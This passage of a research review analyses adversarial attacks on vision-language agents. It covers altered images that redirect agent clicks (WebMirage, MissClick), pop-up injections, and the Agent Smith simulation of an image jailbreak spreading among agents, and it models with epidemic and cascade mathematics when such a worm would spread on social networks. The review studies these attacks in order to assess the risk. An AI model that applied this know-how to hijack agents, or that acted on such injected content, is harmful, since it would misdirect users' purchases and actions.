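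These agents' software gives each clickable element a label. The model might answer that the next action is to click element 21 because it matches the product the user wants. The software extracts only the label and clicks that element. The labels change whenever the page shows different items or puts them in a different order, so an image that always makes the model write "21" will often cause a click on something the attacker doesn't care about. Han and colleagues therefore calculated each image over many rearranged versions of a page, aiming in each version for the label of the attacker's item.

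The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the browser carried out the click on the attacker's item. The 2,250 tasks included 1,710 on 13 public websites, among them Amazon, Airbnb and Care.com, and 540 in a test shop. The agents ran on six open VLMs. The researchers kept only tasks that the agent could complete without an attack and in which it had chosen a different item, so in every success the agent changed its decision. WebMirage succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average, compared with 17.4% for Chameleon, the best of three earlier attacks.

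This comparison favours WebMirage. Both averages come from page versions that the researchers had used to calculate the images. The earlier attacks had other goals, so the researchers also had to adapt them to this task. The adapted Chameleon targeted one fixed label, even on pages where that label belonged to another item. The 17.4% is therefore mostly a result of using a fixed target on a changing page.

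On unseen versions of the public pages, WebMirage still succeeded in 60.9% to 95.1% of cases, depending on the model and the type of site. When GPT-5.5 reworded each user request in 30 ways, average success fell only from 94.1% to 89.8%.

The size of the picture made more difference. In a separate test, an altered picture that filled 2% of the screenshot worked in 62.8% of cases, compared with 97.4% for one that filled 10%. The Bluesky picture in the Oxford study filled slightly more than 10%. WebMirage could succeed with much smaller areas than the moving patches of Bailey and colleagues, partly because its picture could appear only in certain places, such as the slots of a product grid. The agent was also about to click on some item anyway, so the picture mainly had to change the label.

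After the wrong click, the agent usually went through with the purchase or booking. In complete runs with the agent SeeAct, 90.0% reached the wrong click and 86.9% reached the final outcome. Login requirements stopped 43% of the runs that failed between those two points, and pop-ups stopped 32%. The agent changed course in only 9% of them. An agent that has taken a wrong step seems unlikely to reconsider it, at least when the following steps fit its task.

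Han and colleagues also found that agents clicked on the altered item in only 1.8% to 3.0% of cases when it was visible but irrelevant to the user's request. This result matters more for an image worm, because few people ask an agent to pick a post and share it, so the worm would have to cause clicks unrelated to the user's request. WebMirage instead biases a choice the agent already has to make. The agent still carries on with the user's task, though badly, so this falls short of a hijack. The low rate doesn't show that an image worm is impossible, because the researchers treated these clicks as errors and wanted few of them.

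WebMirage images also worked on close relatives of the model used to make them, with success rates between 81.2% and 93.5%. Most of these relatives were newer versions or variants that largely shared a vision encoder with the original. On models from other families, success fell to between 4.5% and 23.8%. Even these rates may overstate the attacker's control, because hundreds of the retail tasks offered exactly four suitable items, and a model that was merely confused by the image could pick the attacker's item by chance. The effect wasn't entirely random, though, since the altered image made the attacker's command more likely in all four pairs of unrelated models. In the most successful pair, the typical probability of each token in that command rose from about 27% to 68%.

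The Oxford patch, by contrast, never worked on a model outside its set, even one from the same family. Target length may explain much of the difference. A WebMirage click depended on about ten tokens, whereas the Oxford program that failed to transfer had 33, all of which had to be right.

Like the Oxford team, Han and colleagues never uploaded an altered image. They swapped it into the page in a browser on their own computer after the page had loaded, so no website processed it. The models they used to make the images were all open and had at most 34 billion parameters, which puts them well behind the models in today's leading commercial agents.

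### Written text and executed clicks

Han and colleagues conclude that tests on models can understate the danger to agents. In the experiments by Liu, Sun and colleagues, testing the model overstated the danger, since the model wrote the attacker's text about four times as often as the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted. Both findings make sense, because a model can write the attacker's text without causing the intended action, or cause the action without writing the whole text.

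The model can write the attacker's text without the action following if the software can't parse the text, if the label now belongs to another element, or if a later step fails. The action can also happen without the full text, because the software ignores most of what the model writes. In the WebMirage tests, a full target answer had 88 tokens on average, and only 9.5 of them determined the click. If the model had a 99% chance of writing each token as the attacker wants, it would produce the whole answer 41% of the time but the decisive part 91% of the time. A test that requires the whole answer would therefore count many successful attacks as failures. The attack itself also worked better when Han and colleagues calculated images to produce only the decisive tokens. The browser then made the attacker's click in 91.9% of cases, compared with 70.4% when the images were calculated to produce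 the full answer.

Some agents use coordinates instead of labels, and there the gap between text and action has a simple numerical form. The model writes the position of a click as digits, for example on a scale from 0 to 1,000 across the screen:

*x* = 100*d*₁ + 10*d*₂ + *d*₃

A score that counts correct tokens can treat a click that hits the intended button and one that misses it as equally wrong. Suppose an attacker wants a click at 420, in the middle of a button that extends from 400 to 440. The outputs 421 and 520 each have one wrong digit, but a click at 421 still hits the button, while a click at 520 lands a tenth of the screen away.

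In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked OS-Atlas and UGround, two open models with 7 billion parameters that read a screenshot and an instruction and write the coordinates of a click. They tried to redirect the click from the correct element to another that they had picked at random on the same screen. An attack that gave equal weight to every token in the answer succeeded in 13.1% of cases on OS-Atlas and 15.6% on UGround. When they gave more weight to the digits that move the click furthest, success rose to 44.9% and 62.7%. Making the model miss the correct element, wherever the click landed, was easier and succeeded in 75.1% and 72.9% of cases.

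An image that makes an agent press a share button would need this kind of control. The target's size mattered little. On OS-Atlas, the attack succeeded on 46.8% of the smallest quarter of targets and 46.2% of the largest quarter. On UGround, the figures were 59.6% and 66.8%. Success fell to 32.0% on OS-Atlas and 52.0% on UGround when the target was among the elements farthest from the correct one.

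But the attackers in these tests had a large advantage over someone who posts a picture, because they could alter every pixel of the screenshot, including the area around the button. The tests also covered only one part of the agent, the model that locates the click, and used still images. As in the WebMirage tests, the user's instruction always included something to click on. The images again rarely worked on a model other than the one they were made for. Only 3.4% of the redirected clicks carried over from OS-Atlas to UGround, and 8.7% from UGround to OS-Atlas.

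The Oxford study's scoring falls between the two approaches. It requires the model's output to match the target program exactly, and the agent's software would run a matching program without further interpretation. The program could still fail after starting, for instance if a window hasn't opened when the next command arrives. The Oxford rates therefore measure how often the model produced the target program, and the attack could take full effect less often.

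### Pop-ups that anyone can see

An attacker doesn't need to hide an attack if nobody is watching the agent work. For *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) placed pop-ups on agents' screens that experienced users would recognise and ignore. Each pop-up contained a few words to attract attention, an instruction to click and something that looked like a button. The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 50 desktop tasks and 72 website tasks.

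On average, the agents tried to click on the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. No combination of model and test environment had a rate below 62%. The researchers counted these attempts but didn't carry out the clicks, so the rate doesn't measure any resulting harm.

The 86% also depends on the generous assumption that the attacker knows what the user has asked for. By default, the pop-up displayed a short summary of the request, so that clicking on it looked like part of the task. Zhang and colleagues also tested pop-ups designed without this knowledge. A desktop agent that received only screenshots still clicked on a fake virus warning in 90.0% of steps. The rate was 58.3% for a desktop agent that also received labels and text descriptions of on-screen elements, and only 1.1% in the web tasks. When the attacker guessed the user's request from the content of the screen, the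 rates were 53.9%, 34.4% and 8.0%, in the same order. Blank pop-ups attracted almost no clicks, so the words caused the effect.

This may help explain why written instructions did so badly in the WebMirage comparison. One of the earlier attacks in that study inserted a generic command into the page's text and succeeded in only 4.8% to 9.6% of cases. The models were different too, so the comparison is loose.

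Zhang and colleagues had no access to the parameters of any of the five models, and the same pop-up design worked on products from three companies. A readable message therefore avoids much of the transfer problem that perturbations face. But people can read it too, and a post that openly tells machines to click on it would be easy to report and remove. All five models date from 2024, so their successors may respond quite differently.

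A success rate per step can also give the wrong impression of the risk over a whole task. In one test, in which every step came with a reminder to ignore pop-ups, agents clicked in 10.4% of steps but at least once in 44% of tasks. If each exposure carries an independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one click after *n* exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 10.4%, the attack has a 42% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent exposures. An agent that keeps a post on its screen for several steps also gives the attack several chances, but they won't be independent if the screen hardly changes.

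The pop-ups often failed when the user wanted information that was already on the page, because the agent could return the answer without clicking on anything. Summarising a social media feed is one such task. Aichberger and colleagues used it for their mid-task test, and the altered picture still made the model write the attacker's program in 38% to 67% of cases on unseen screens. A perturbation can apparently override a task that gives the agent no reason to click, at least when the attacker has been able to study the model.

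## Simulated populations of agents that pass images to one another

The agents in the tests so far worked alone and couldn't pass images to one another. To find out how an altered image might spread, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated populations of up to a million VLM agents that chat in pairs and send each other pictures. In the largest population, the image took over almost every agent within about 30 rounds of chat. The study also derives a simple condition under which such an image dies out, and later researchers have reused both the condition and the simulation. But the agents had to send a picture in every chat, so the experiment didn't test whether an image can make an agent share it.

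### How the agents exchange pictures

Each simulated agent has a VLM, a short text memory, an album of pictures, and a retrieval program that selects pictures from the album. In the standard setup, the text memory holds the last three exchanges and the album holds ten pictures. When either is full, a new entry replaces the oldest. The researchers gave each agent an invented character, such as a snooty frog whose hobby is nature, so the agents would talk about different things.

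In each round, the software randomly divides the population into equal numbers of questioners and answerers and pairs each questioner with an answerer. The questioner writes a short plan describing a picture to discuss. The retrieval program uses CLIP, which turns text and pictures into vectors, to select the picture whose vector is closest to the plan's. The questioner then writes a question about the picture and sends both to the answerer, which replies. Both agents add the exchange to their text memories. The answerer also saves the picture in its album and may send it to another agent when it becomes a questioner in a later round.

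To take over the population, an image has to meet three conditions, whatever characters the agents have and whatever they have been talking about:

- the retrieval program selects the image whenever it is in the questioner's album;
- the image makes the questioner ask the attacker's question;
- the image makes the answerer give the attacker's answer.

Gu and colleagues calculated their images with full access to the VLM and to CLIP, using sample conversations from a population that was not under attack. They tested the images on new agents with different characters and albums. The target question and the target answer were the same harmful sentence, which the model would not normally write, and only an exact copy counted as success. In one test, the target was a function call, which is text that an agent's software can execute. Almost every agent wrote it before round 24. The function was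 a placeholder that only printed a message.

The study distinguishes between carriers, which have the image in their albums, and infected agents, which are carriers that also write the target text. Carriers can pass the image on whether or not they are infected, which matters when comparing the simulation with a social network.

### When the image spreads and when it dies out

Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image at the start of a round. A population of *N* agents forms *N*/2 pairs. If the population is large, the chance that a pair has a questioner with the image and an answerer without it is *c*(1 − *c*). The questioner in such a pair passes the image on with probability *β*, the infection rate, so the round adds about (*N*/2) × *βc*(1 − *c*) carriers. At the same time, each carrier loses the image with probability *γ*, the recovery rate, because newer pictures push it out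 of the album. Dividing by *N* gives the share of carriers in the next round:

*cₜ₊₁* = *cₜ* + *βcₜ*(1 − *cₜ*)/2 − *γcₜ*

If time runs continuously instead of in rounds, this becomes

d*c*/d*t* = *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*

The share stops changing when gains equal losses. This happens when nobody carries the image, or when *β*(1 − *c*)/2 = *γ*, which gives a long-run share of

*c* = 1 − 2*γ*/*β*

If *β* is greater than 2*γ*, the population approaches this share however few carriers it starts with. Otherwise, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the image dies out however many carriers there were at the start.

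The reproduction number leads to the same threshold. A carrier is a questioner in half of the rounds and keeps the image for 1/*γ* rounds on average. While almost nobody else has the image, each carrier therefore creates

*R* = *β*/(2*γ*)

new carriers, and *R* exceeds 1 exactly when *β* exceeds 2*γ*.

Suppose carriers pass the image on in 90% of their opportunities and have a 10% chance of losing it each round. Then *R* is 4.5, and the share of carriers settles at 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 78%. If the chance of losing the image rises to 45%, *R* is exactly 1 and the image dies out slowly. A population that starts with half its agents carrying the image would still have about 2% carriers after 100 rounds. If the chance of losing the image is above 45%, the decline is exponential.

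Gu and colleagues offer the threshold as a target for defenders, but leave open how to build a defence that meets it. Such a defence doesn't have to protect every agent, as long as it reduces *β* or raises *γ* far enough.

Above the threshold, a larger population delays the image's spread only slightly. If every carrier always passes the image on and never loses it (*β* = 1 and *γ* = 0), the continuous formula predicts that the number of carriers initially grows by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, per round. A population a thousand times larger then needs 2 × ln 1000, or about 14, more rounds, which is the study's figure for a billion agents compared with a million. In the round-by-round formula, the growth factor is only 1.5, because an agent that has just received the image can't send it until the next round. This makes the delay ln 1000/ln 1.5, or about 17 rounds. Since the simulated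 agents chat in rounds, 17 is the better estimate.

Both formulas describe averages in large populations, so they leave out luck at the start. A single carrier may lose the image before passing it on. Let *q* be the chance that the image dies out when it starts with one carrier. In one round, that carrier either keeps the image or loses it, and either creates a second carrier or doesn't, so

*q* = (*γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*) × (1 − *β*/2 + *βq*/2)

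With *β* = 0.9 and *γ* = 0.1, the solution below 1 is about 0.14. An image that starts with one agent therefore has about a 14% chance of disappearing early, even if it would otherwise eventually reach 78% of the population. With a hundred initial carriers, the chance is practically zero.

### What happened in the simulations

In the main experiments, 256 agents ran the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, and one of them started with the altered image. The alteration changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The agents' instructions encouraged long and varied conversation. By round 8, 17% of the agents had written the target text at least once. The cumulative share rose to 89% by round 16 and to over 99% by round 24. In round 24 alone, 98% of the agents wrote it. These figures are averages over five target sentences.

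The researchers also tried shorter, more uniform conversations, with two sizes of pixel perturbation and two widths of altered border. All four attacks produced the same cumulative shares: 23.05% by round 8, 93.75% by round 16 and 99.61%, or all but one agent, by round 24. The most likely explanation is that the experiments used the same sequence of random pairings and that nearly every carrier passed the image on whenever it could. If so, a better image would not have spread faster, because the pairings determined the speed.

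Gu and colleagues compared their attack with simpler ones. An attacker who takes over one new agent per round by hand would reach an eighth of the population after 32 rounds. Readable instructions infected no agents, whether placed in a picture or planted in an agent's text memory. Visible pop-ups were much more successful against the commercial models that Zhang, Yu and Yang tested, so the failure of written instructions here may be specific to LLaVA-1.5 or to the wording.

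Reducing the size of the album slowed the image down. In a set of runs with a budget of 8 steps, the results were:

| Pictures in the album | Infected at least once by round 16 | Infected in round 16 | First round with 90% infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.6% | 44.1% | 23.8 |
| 4 | 80.2% | 72.0% | 19.0 |
| 6 | 91.5% | 85.7% | 18.0 |
| 8 | 91.5% | 85.9% | 17.6 |
| 10 | 91.2% | 85.5% | 18.0 |

The way the album works explains why a smaller one didn't stop the spread. An agent with room for *k* pictures loses the altered image after receiving *k* new ones. Agents ask questions as often as they answer them, so by then it has also sent out about *k* pictures. If the retrieval program selects the altered image with probability *β* each time, then *R*, the average number of times the agent sends that image before losing it, is about *kβ*. *R* falls below 1 only if the program selects the image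 less than half the time from an album of two pictures, or less than 10% of the time from an album of ten.

The spread equation can also greatly underestimate the long-run share of infected agents, though its threshold for early growth isn't affected. With an album of two pictures, an agent loses the image after about four rounds, so *γ* is about 0.25, and the equation predicts that at most 50% of agents will carry the image in the long run. In the simulation, more than 90% became infected. The equation assumes that carriers lose the image at a constant rate, but in a heavily infected population many of the new pictures are copies of the same image, so agents that lose one copy often still have another. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the rates can change from round to round and treat them as constants for simplicity.

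Increasing the text memory from three exchanges to fifteen changed the cumulative share at round 16 by only a few percentage points in most settings.

### One image in a million agents

In the study's million-agent run, the researchers placed copies of the same image in the albums of 1,024 agents to save computing time. The 32 rounds still took nearly a month on eight high-end graphics processors. The study's title refers to a single image and a million agents, and its opening illustration describes an attacker who gives the image to one randomly chosen agent, but the runs that started from one agent had 256 or 1,024 agents.

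Starting with more than one carrier mostly affects how long the spread takes. Having 1,024 carriers among about a million agents gives the same starting share as one carrier among 1,024. Gu and colleagues used this share in populations of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million agents. In round 22, 95.0%, 96.0% and 96.2% of agents were infected, so population size made almost no difference.

The round-by-round formula implies that, if the number of carriers multiplies by 1.5 each round, the image needs about 17 rounds to spread from one agent to 1,024. Starting from one agent, the million-agent run would therefore have taken roughly 44 to 48 rounds to infect nearly everyone, instead of the reported 27 to 31. Nobody ran that experiment, but the estimated spread is still fast, and the headline claim is plausible for this simulated world.

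The same formula shows that the image spread at close to the maximum speed. With *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0, it predicts that 96.3% of agents will carry the image in round 22, almost exactly the share that Gu and colleagues found infected in the largest run. Nearly every carrier must have sent the image at nearly every opportunity, and nearly every recipient must have written the target text.

### Damaged copies and a second model

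Gu and colleagues randomly flipped, resized and JPEG-compressed pictures during the simulation to test whether damaged copies still worked. The share of infected agents still rose to around 90%, then fluctuated noticeably.

This test was easier for the attacker than a real platform would be. The researchers had designed the images to withstand these three kinds of damage, and they allowed larger changes than in the main experiments, up to 32 steps out of 255 for the pixel attack. They don't say whether the damage built up with each copy, as it could when agents save a picture and upload it again.

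In another experiment, half the agents ran LLaVA-1.5 and half ran InstructBLIP. Almost all agents of both kinds became infected. The researchers had calculated the image for both models, so the result is consistent with the poor transfer in the single-model tests.

### The agents had to forward something

In *Agent Smith*, the questioner sends a picture in every chat and the answerer's software saves it, so to spread, the altered image only has to be the picture that the retrieval program selects. An agent on a social media feed, by contrast, can read posts without sharing any.

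Ordinary pictures also replicate in the simulation. In an album of ten, the program selects an average picture 10% of the time, and an agent sends about ten pictures before it loses any given one. The average picture therefore has a reproduction number of 10 × 0.1 = 1. An altered image that the program always selects has a reproduction number of 10, ten times that of an ordinary picture. WebMirage had a similar advantage in the web shopping tests.

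Gu and colleagues' measurement of *β* confirms this. They calculated it as the share of cases in which the retrieval program selected the altered image from a carrier's album, whether or not the image hijacked an agent. They used this measure because a selected image always went to the answerer.

When the researchers allowed only very small changes to the image, the attack sometimes failed in the more varied conversations. They examined three such runs. The infected share grew very slowly in one, suddenly collapsed in another, and stayed low throughout the third. In all three, *β* remained high, so the image kept spreading from album to album, but few agents wrote the target text. The researchers suggest that the conversations had become different from those they had used to calculate the image.

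On a social network, an image that had stopped hijacking agents would also have stopped spreading through them. Suppose that an agent passes the image on only if the image first hijacks it, and that this happens with probability *h*. The reproduction number becomes

*R* = *hβ*/(2*γ*)

With *β* = 0.9 and *γ* = 0.1 as before, *R* is 4.5*h*, so the image spreads only if it hijacks more than 22% of the agents that could pass it on. If it hijacks 10%, *R* is 0.45 and the image dies out. In the model from *Agent Smith*, the same image would still reach 78% of the population, although few of the carriers would do anything harmful.

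For comparison, the attack that Liu, Sun and colleagues tested on complete agents succeeded in 20.3% of cases. Using that rate for *h* would give *R* = 0.91, just below the threshold. The experiments are too different for this to be a forecast, since one involved terminal commands and the other chat, but it illustrates how an attack can succeed fairly often and still fail to spread.

The infection rates came from strict scoring, and a more lenient measure gave higher ones. In the failed runs, agents often wrote the target text with a few words replaced or an irrelevant sentence added. Such a near copy does the same harm if the text is abusive language, but often wouldn't work if it is a command that software has to execute.

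A hijack can also help the image spread, even here. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of defences that uses the same simulated world, describes a feedback loop in which harmful text in an agent's memory makes the agent's plans more likely to lead the retrieval program back to the altered image. The runs with high *β* and few infections suggest that the image could spread without this feedback.

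*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a theoretical account of how bad behaviour spreads between agents, separates whether a channel exists between agents from whether the receiving agent adopts the behaviour. *Agent Smith* combines the two in one chat. An image worm can use the channel only after an agent has adopted the behaviour.

Gu and colleagues recognised that agents operating computers were a more realistic setting. They suggest that an attacker could alter part of a screenshot, such as an app icon, and that the image might then spread among these agents, but their experiments don't include screens, buttons or posts.

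### Known models and random partners

The mixed population would also behave differently if an agent had to be hijacked before it shared the image. In *Agent Smith*, an agent whose model resists the image still passes it on if its retrieval program selects it. On a social network, such an agent would not pass it on.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* extends the reproduction number to populations with several kinds of model. It uses a table, called a next-generation matrix, that records how many new cases one case of each kind causes in its own kind and in every other kind. Spread is possible if the matrix's spectral radius, which measures overall growth from one generation of cases to the next, exceeds 1.

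In the simplest case, the image works on only one model, and agents meet at random. The spectral radius is then the share of agents using that model multiplied by the *R* the image would have if all agents used that model. For the spectral radius to exceed 1, the share must be more than 22% if that *R* is 4.5, and more than two thirds if it is 1.5.

Wu and colleagues tested a more varied population, in which each agent randomly received one of two VLMs and one of two retrieval encoders. They report that the attack performed worse than in a uniform population. They also acknowledge that the attack and their defence had been tested in only one simulated environment, and that both would need changes for agents with different procedures.

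Random pairing also helps the image spread, because every agent can meet every other and a carrier soon finds partners that haven't seen the image. If agents only talk to a few fixed neighbours, carriers increasingly send the image to agents that already have it. *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (2024) tested a text attack on 20 agents with limited connections. The attack's average success rate was only 44.2% when the agents formed a line and 38.9% when they formed a star, where all contact goes through a central agent. These results can't isolate the effect of the network, because the attack used text and a different model.

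*Agent Smith* has become a standard test bed, but repeat experiments have produced quite different infection speeds. Wu and colleagues used 128 agents and a budget of 8 steps. Without a defence, 36.7% of the agents had been infected by round 16, compared with 89% in the original study. Infection should have spread through a population half the size slightly sooner, so carriers must have passed the image on less often or agents must have responded to it less often. The published figures also contain an error, because in two of the four undefended settings 60.9% of agents are infected in round 16 but only 43.8% have ever been infected by then.

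*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* also used 128 agents, but started with four carriers. With a budget of 16 steps and no defence, 60.9% of the LLaVA agents had been infected by round 8 and all of them by round 24. Starting with four carriers instead of one saves about three rounds, so the speeds in the three studies aren't directly comparable. The attack also reached every agent in a population running Qwen2-VL, a more recent model, although no more than 91% were infected in any one round. The study reports similar success on InternVL2, but the figures are identical in every column to those for InstructBLIP, so one set may be a copying mistake.

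Researchers have used similar equations for text worms. *AgentWorm* assumes that each agent contacts five others per cycle and that an infected agent has a 5% chance of recovering in each cycle. Under these assumptions, about 95% of agents end up infected even with the most resistant model in the study. The attack's success rate comes from experiments, but the contact and recovery rates are assumed, and they largely determine the result. If each agent made one contact every ten cycles and the success rate stayed at 40%, an infected agent would infect 0.04 others per cycle. This is below the 5% chance of recovery, so the worm would die out.

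Infections grew more slowly in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a more recent simulation in which an attack spreads through the memories of language-model agents. Agents infected in the first 15 time steps infected an average (*R*) of between 1.3 and 2.1 others, depending on the model, compared with up to ten for an image in *Agent Smith*. The typical delay between an agent's infection and the infections it caused was 10 time steps, mainly because the schedule gave agents few turns. As the number of uninfected agents shrank, *R* fell below 1, and total infections grew roughly linearly rather than exponentially.

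A few agents did most of the spreading. One of them infected 19 others, which raised the average for its model considerably. The study had only three runs per model, with 19 to 30 early infections each, so its reproduction numbers (*R*) are rough. With so few cases, the average *R* can depend heavily on whether the attack reaches one of the high-spreading agents early.

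## What spread through a social media feed would take

The equations for agents that chat in random pairs don't carry over to a social media feed, where agents don't have to share anything. The steps in Gal's example lead to a different formula. On average, each reshare by an agent causes this many new ones:

*R* = *n* × *s* × *h* × *c* × *v*

- *n* is the number of agents that see the share;
- *s* is the fraction of those agents whose model is susceptible to the image;
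- *h* is the chance that the image hijacks a susceptible agent;
- *c* is the chance that a hijacked agent completes the share;
- *v* is the chance that the image still works after the platform's re-encoding.

Suppose that 4 agents see each share, a quarter of them are susceptible, the image hijacks half of those, 80% of hijacked agents complete the share, and half of the images survive re-encoding. All the numbers in this example are inventions. They give

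*R* = 4 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2

Ten shares then lead to two more, and the spread soon stops. A cascade, meaning a post together with all the reshares that descend from it, has an average size of

1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 shares

If 40 agents see each share, *R* is 2. New shares then double with each generation, reaching about a thousand in the tenth. Growth slows only when most susceptible agents have seen the image.

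The break-even point is 20 agents per share, but it would be about 39 if hijacking and sharing together succeeded at the 20.3% rate that Liu, Sun and colleagues measured.

The number of agents that see a shared post depends on how many followers the account has, how many of them let an agent read their feed, and how likely each agent is to come across the post. If an account has 200 followers, 10% of them use an agent, and each agent has a 20% chance of seeing the post, then 4 agents see it on average. For 20 agents to see it, half of the followers would have to use one. On a network populated by agents, nearly every viewer would be an agent.

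The number of people who use AI agents is a poor estimate of this figure, because an agent that writes code or fills in forms may never open a feed. An agent that reads feeds can see posts only while running, which affects how fast and how far the image spreads.

*MIP against Agent* also mentions images that make an agent like or comment on a post. These actions don't create a new share, but they could help the image spread if the platform shows popular posts to more people, which would increase *n*.

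### People as carriers

Suppose that people who like the picture add an average of 0.9 reshares per share, counting only copies that still work on agents. With the 0.2 from agents, the total is 1.1, so the number of new shares grows by 10% per generation. Neither group would sustain the spread alone, and cascades would average 1.25 shares with only agents resharing and 10 with only people.

In this example, people make 82% of the reshares, but the agents' reshares matter because people alone bring the picture close to the threshold. Even if agents added only 0.05 reshares per share, the average cascade would double from 10 shares to 20. The same 0.05 would make almost no difference for a picture that people rarely repost.

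Adding the two numbers assumes that a share has the same effect whoever makes it. That may be wrong, because an agent's repost could look out of character for the account's owner, and followers might ignore it. A next-generation matrix keeps the steps separate:

| Who makes the share | New shares by agents | New shares by people |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | 0.2 (agent to agent) | 0.9 (agent to user) |
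| A person | 0.2 (user to agent) | 0.9 (user to user) |

When agent-to-agent and user-to-user spread are each below 1, the image can still spread if

(agent to user) × (user to agent) > (1 − agent to agent) × (1 − user to user)

With the numbers in the table, the left side is 0.18 and the right side is 0.08, so the image spreads. If people reposted only a third as much of what agents share, the agent-to-user number would fall to 0.3 and the left side to 0.06. The image would then die out, even though the attack on the agents was the same.

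### How far ordinary posts travel

Data from Twitter suggest that 0.9 reshares per share is far above average. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, studied links to news stories, videos, pictures and petitions that users posted between July 2011 and June 2012. They reconstructed roughly a billion cascades by matching each repost with the earlier post that most likely prompted it.

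On average, ten original posts led to three reposts. About 99% of all posts were either originals or reposts by direct followers of the original poster. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goldstein, Watts and Goel, 2012), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found very similar patterns in seven kinds of online activity, including networked games.

An average cascade of 1.3 posts corresponds to 0.23 reposts per post, since 1/(1 − 0.23) is about 1.3. Adding the 0.2 reposts per post from agents in the example would raise the total to 0.43 and the average cascade to about 1.8 posts. For the total to reach 1, about 15 agents would have to see each post instead of 4.

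A few posts spread much further than average. One cascade in 4,000 reached at least 100 posts, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000. If most of these had spread from person to person over many generations, an image worm could follow the same routes. To measure how they spread, Goel and colleagues calculated each large cascade's "structural virality", the average number of steps between pairs of its posts. If everyone reposts directly from one account, any two reposts are two steps apart, so the average is about 2. Long branching chains give higher values.

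For pictures, the typical value was below 3 even in cascades of 10,000 posts or more, and larger cascades were no more viral by this measure than smaller ones. Most large picture cascades therefore consisted mainly of followers reposting directly from one account. Goel and colleagues suspect that the original accounts often belonged to celebrities.

An altered picture could spread in the same way and do a lot of harm even if its spread couldn't sustain itself. Suppose an account with ten million followers posts it, and 1% of them have an agent that sees it. With the other invented rates unchanged, each of these 100,000 agents has a 5% chance of resharing the picture, so they reshare it about 5,000 times. If 4 agents see each reshare, *R* is still 0.2, and the cascade ends after about 6,250 reshares. This could look like a worm to an observer, but about 5,000 of those reshares would come directly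 from the original post.

Goel and colleagues also simulated cascades on a network of 25 million accounts with a Twitter-like distribution of followers. The best match to the real data averaged about 0.5 new reposts per post, which is higher than the 0.23 implied by the average cascade but still well below 1. So even the rare large cascades don't require a reproduction number above 1. The simulation did not reproduce how much real cascades of the same size differ in shape.

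The data are old and describe sharing by people rather than agents. A Twitter timeline at that time contained posts and retweets from the accounts a user followed, and showed each tweet at most once, no matter how many of those accounts had retweeted it. A feed that recommends posts from strangers could expose many more agents to the same image.

### Accounts with very large followings

An average can also mislead because a few accounts have far more followers than the rest. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied infections on networks where most members have few links and a few have enormous numbers. They found that a large enough network of this kind has no epidemic threshold, so an infection can persist no matter how low its spreading rate is.

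Another invented example shows why. Suppose that 99 accounts out of 100 expose one agent each time they share a post, and the remaining account exposes 301. The average is still 4, and with a 5% chance of a reshare per agent, *R* is still 0.2. But if links work in both directions, the remaining account also receives posts from 301 others, so the image is 301 times as likely to reach it as an ordinary account. If it shares the image, about 15 agents will reshare it on average.

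Goel and colleagues give the threshold for a random network of this kind as

*R* = 1/(1 + (*σ*/*k*)²)

where *k* is the average number of links and *σ* is their standard deviation. In the example, *k* is 4 and *σ* is about 30, so the threshold is about 0.018 instead of 1. An *R* of 0.2 is then more than enough.

However, an infection that can persist may still be rare. In the model that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated, the long-run share of infected members at low spreading rates is approximately

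2e^(−1/(3*λ*))

where *λ* is the rate at which the infection crosses a link, divided by the rate at which members recover. If *λ* is 0.1, about 7% of members are infected. If it is 0.05, the share is about 0.25%, and if it is 0.02, it is about one in nine million. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani argue that this explains a puzzle in data on 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Many of those viruses survived for months after antivirus software could remove them, but affected only a tiny fraction of computers.

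In this model, members can catch the infection again after recovering, whereas a user rarely reposts the same picture twice. But a later review, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, reports that the threshold is also missing in models where members can't be infected again.

A more serious difference is that following works in one direction on many social networks. A celebrity with ten million followers may follow only a few hundred accounts, so a post that spreads among ordinary users is not especially likely to appear in the celebrity's feed. If the number of accounts users follow is unrelated to how many followers they have, the threshold for *R* goes back to 1. Real networks probably lie in between. Popular accounts make large outbreaks possible at a lower *R*, but the missing threshold doesn't mean any altered image would spread through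 a feed.

### What happens to an uploaded picture

*Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) summarises how Facebook re-encodes pictures, which earlier researchers worked out by comparing pictures before and after upload. Facebook converts the file, shrinks it if it exceeds 2,048 pixels, applies a filter that improves its appearance, and compresses it as a JPEG. The amount of compression varies from picture to picture, according to a rule that outsiders don't know.

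Liu, Zhou and colleagues uploaded altered pictures to Facebook and to two Chinese platforms, WeChat and QQ, then downloaded them again. The target was an image classifier, a model that only names what a picture shows. They compared ordinary perturbations with others calculated to withstand the platform's processing. The table shows how often the pictures made one widely used classifier give a wrong answer:

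| Platform | Pictures tested | Ordinary perturbation, before upload | Ordinary perturbation, after upload | Processing-aware perturbation, after upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 200 | 98% | 45% | 93% |
| WeChat | 100 | 100% | 20% | 64% |
| QQ | 50 | 100% | 8% | 60% |

Re-encoding therefore stopped most ordinary perturbations in these tests, but a much smaller share of those designed to survive it. After upload to Facebook, the success rate of ordinary perturbations against this classifier ranged from 12% to 81.5%, depending on the attack method.

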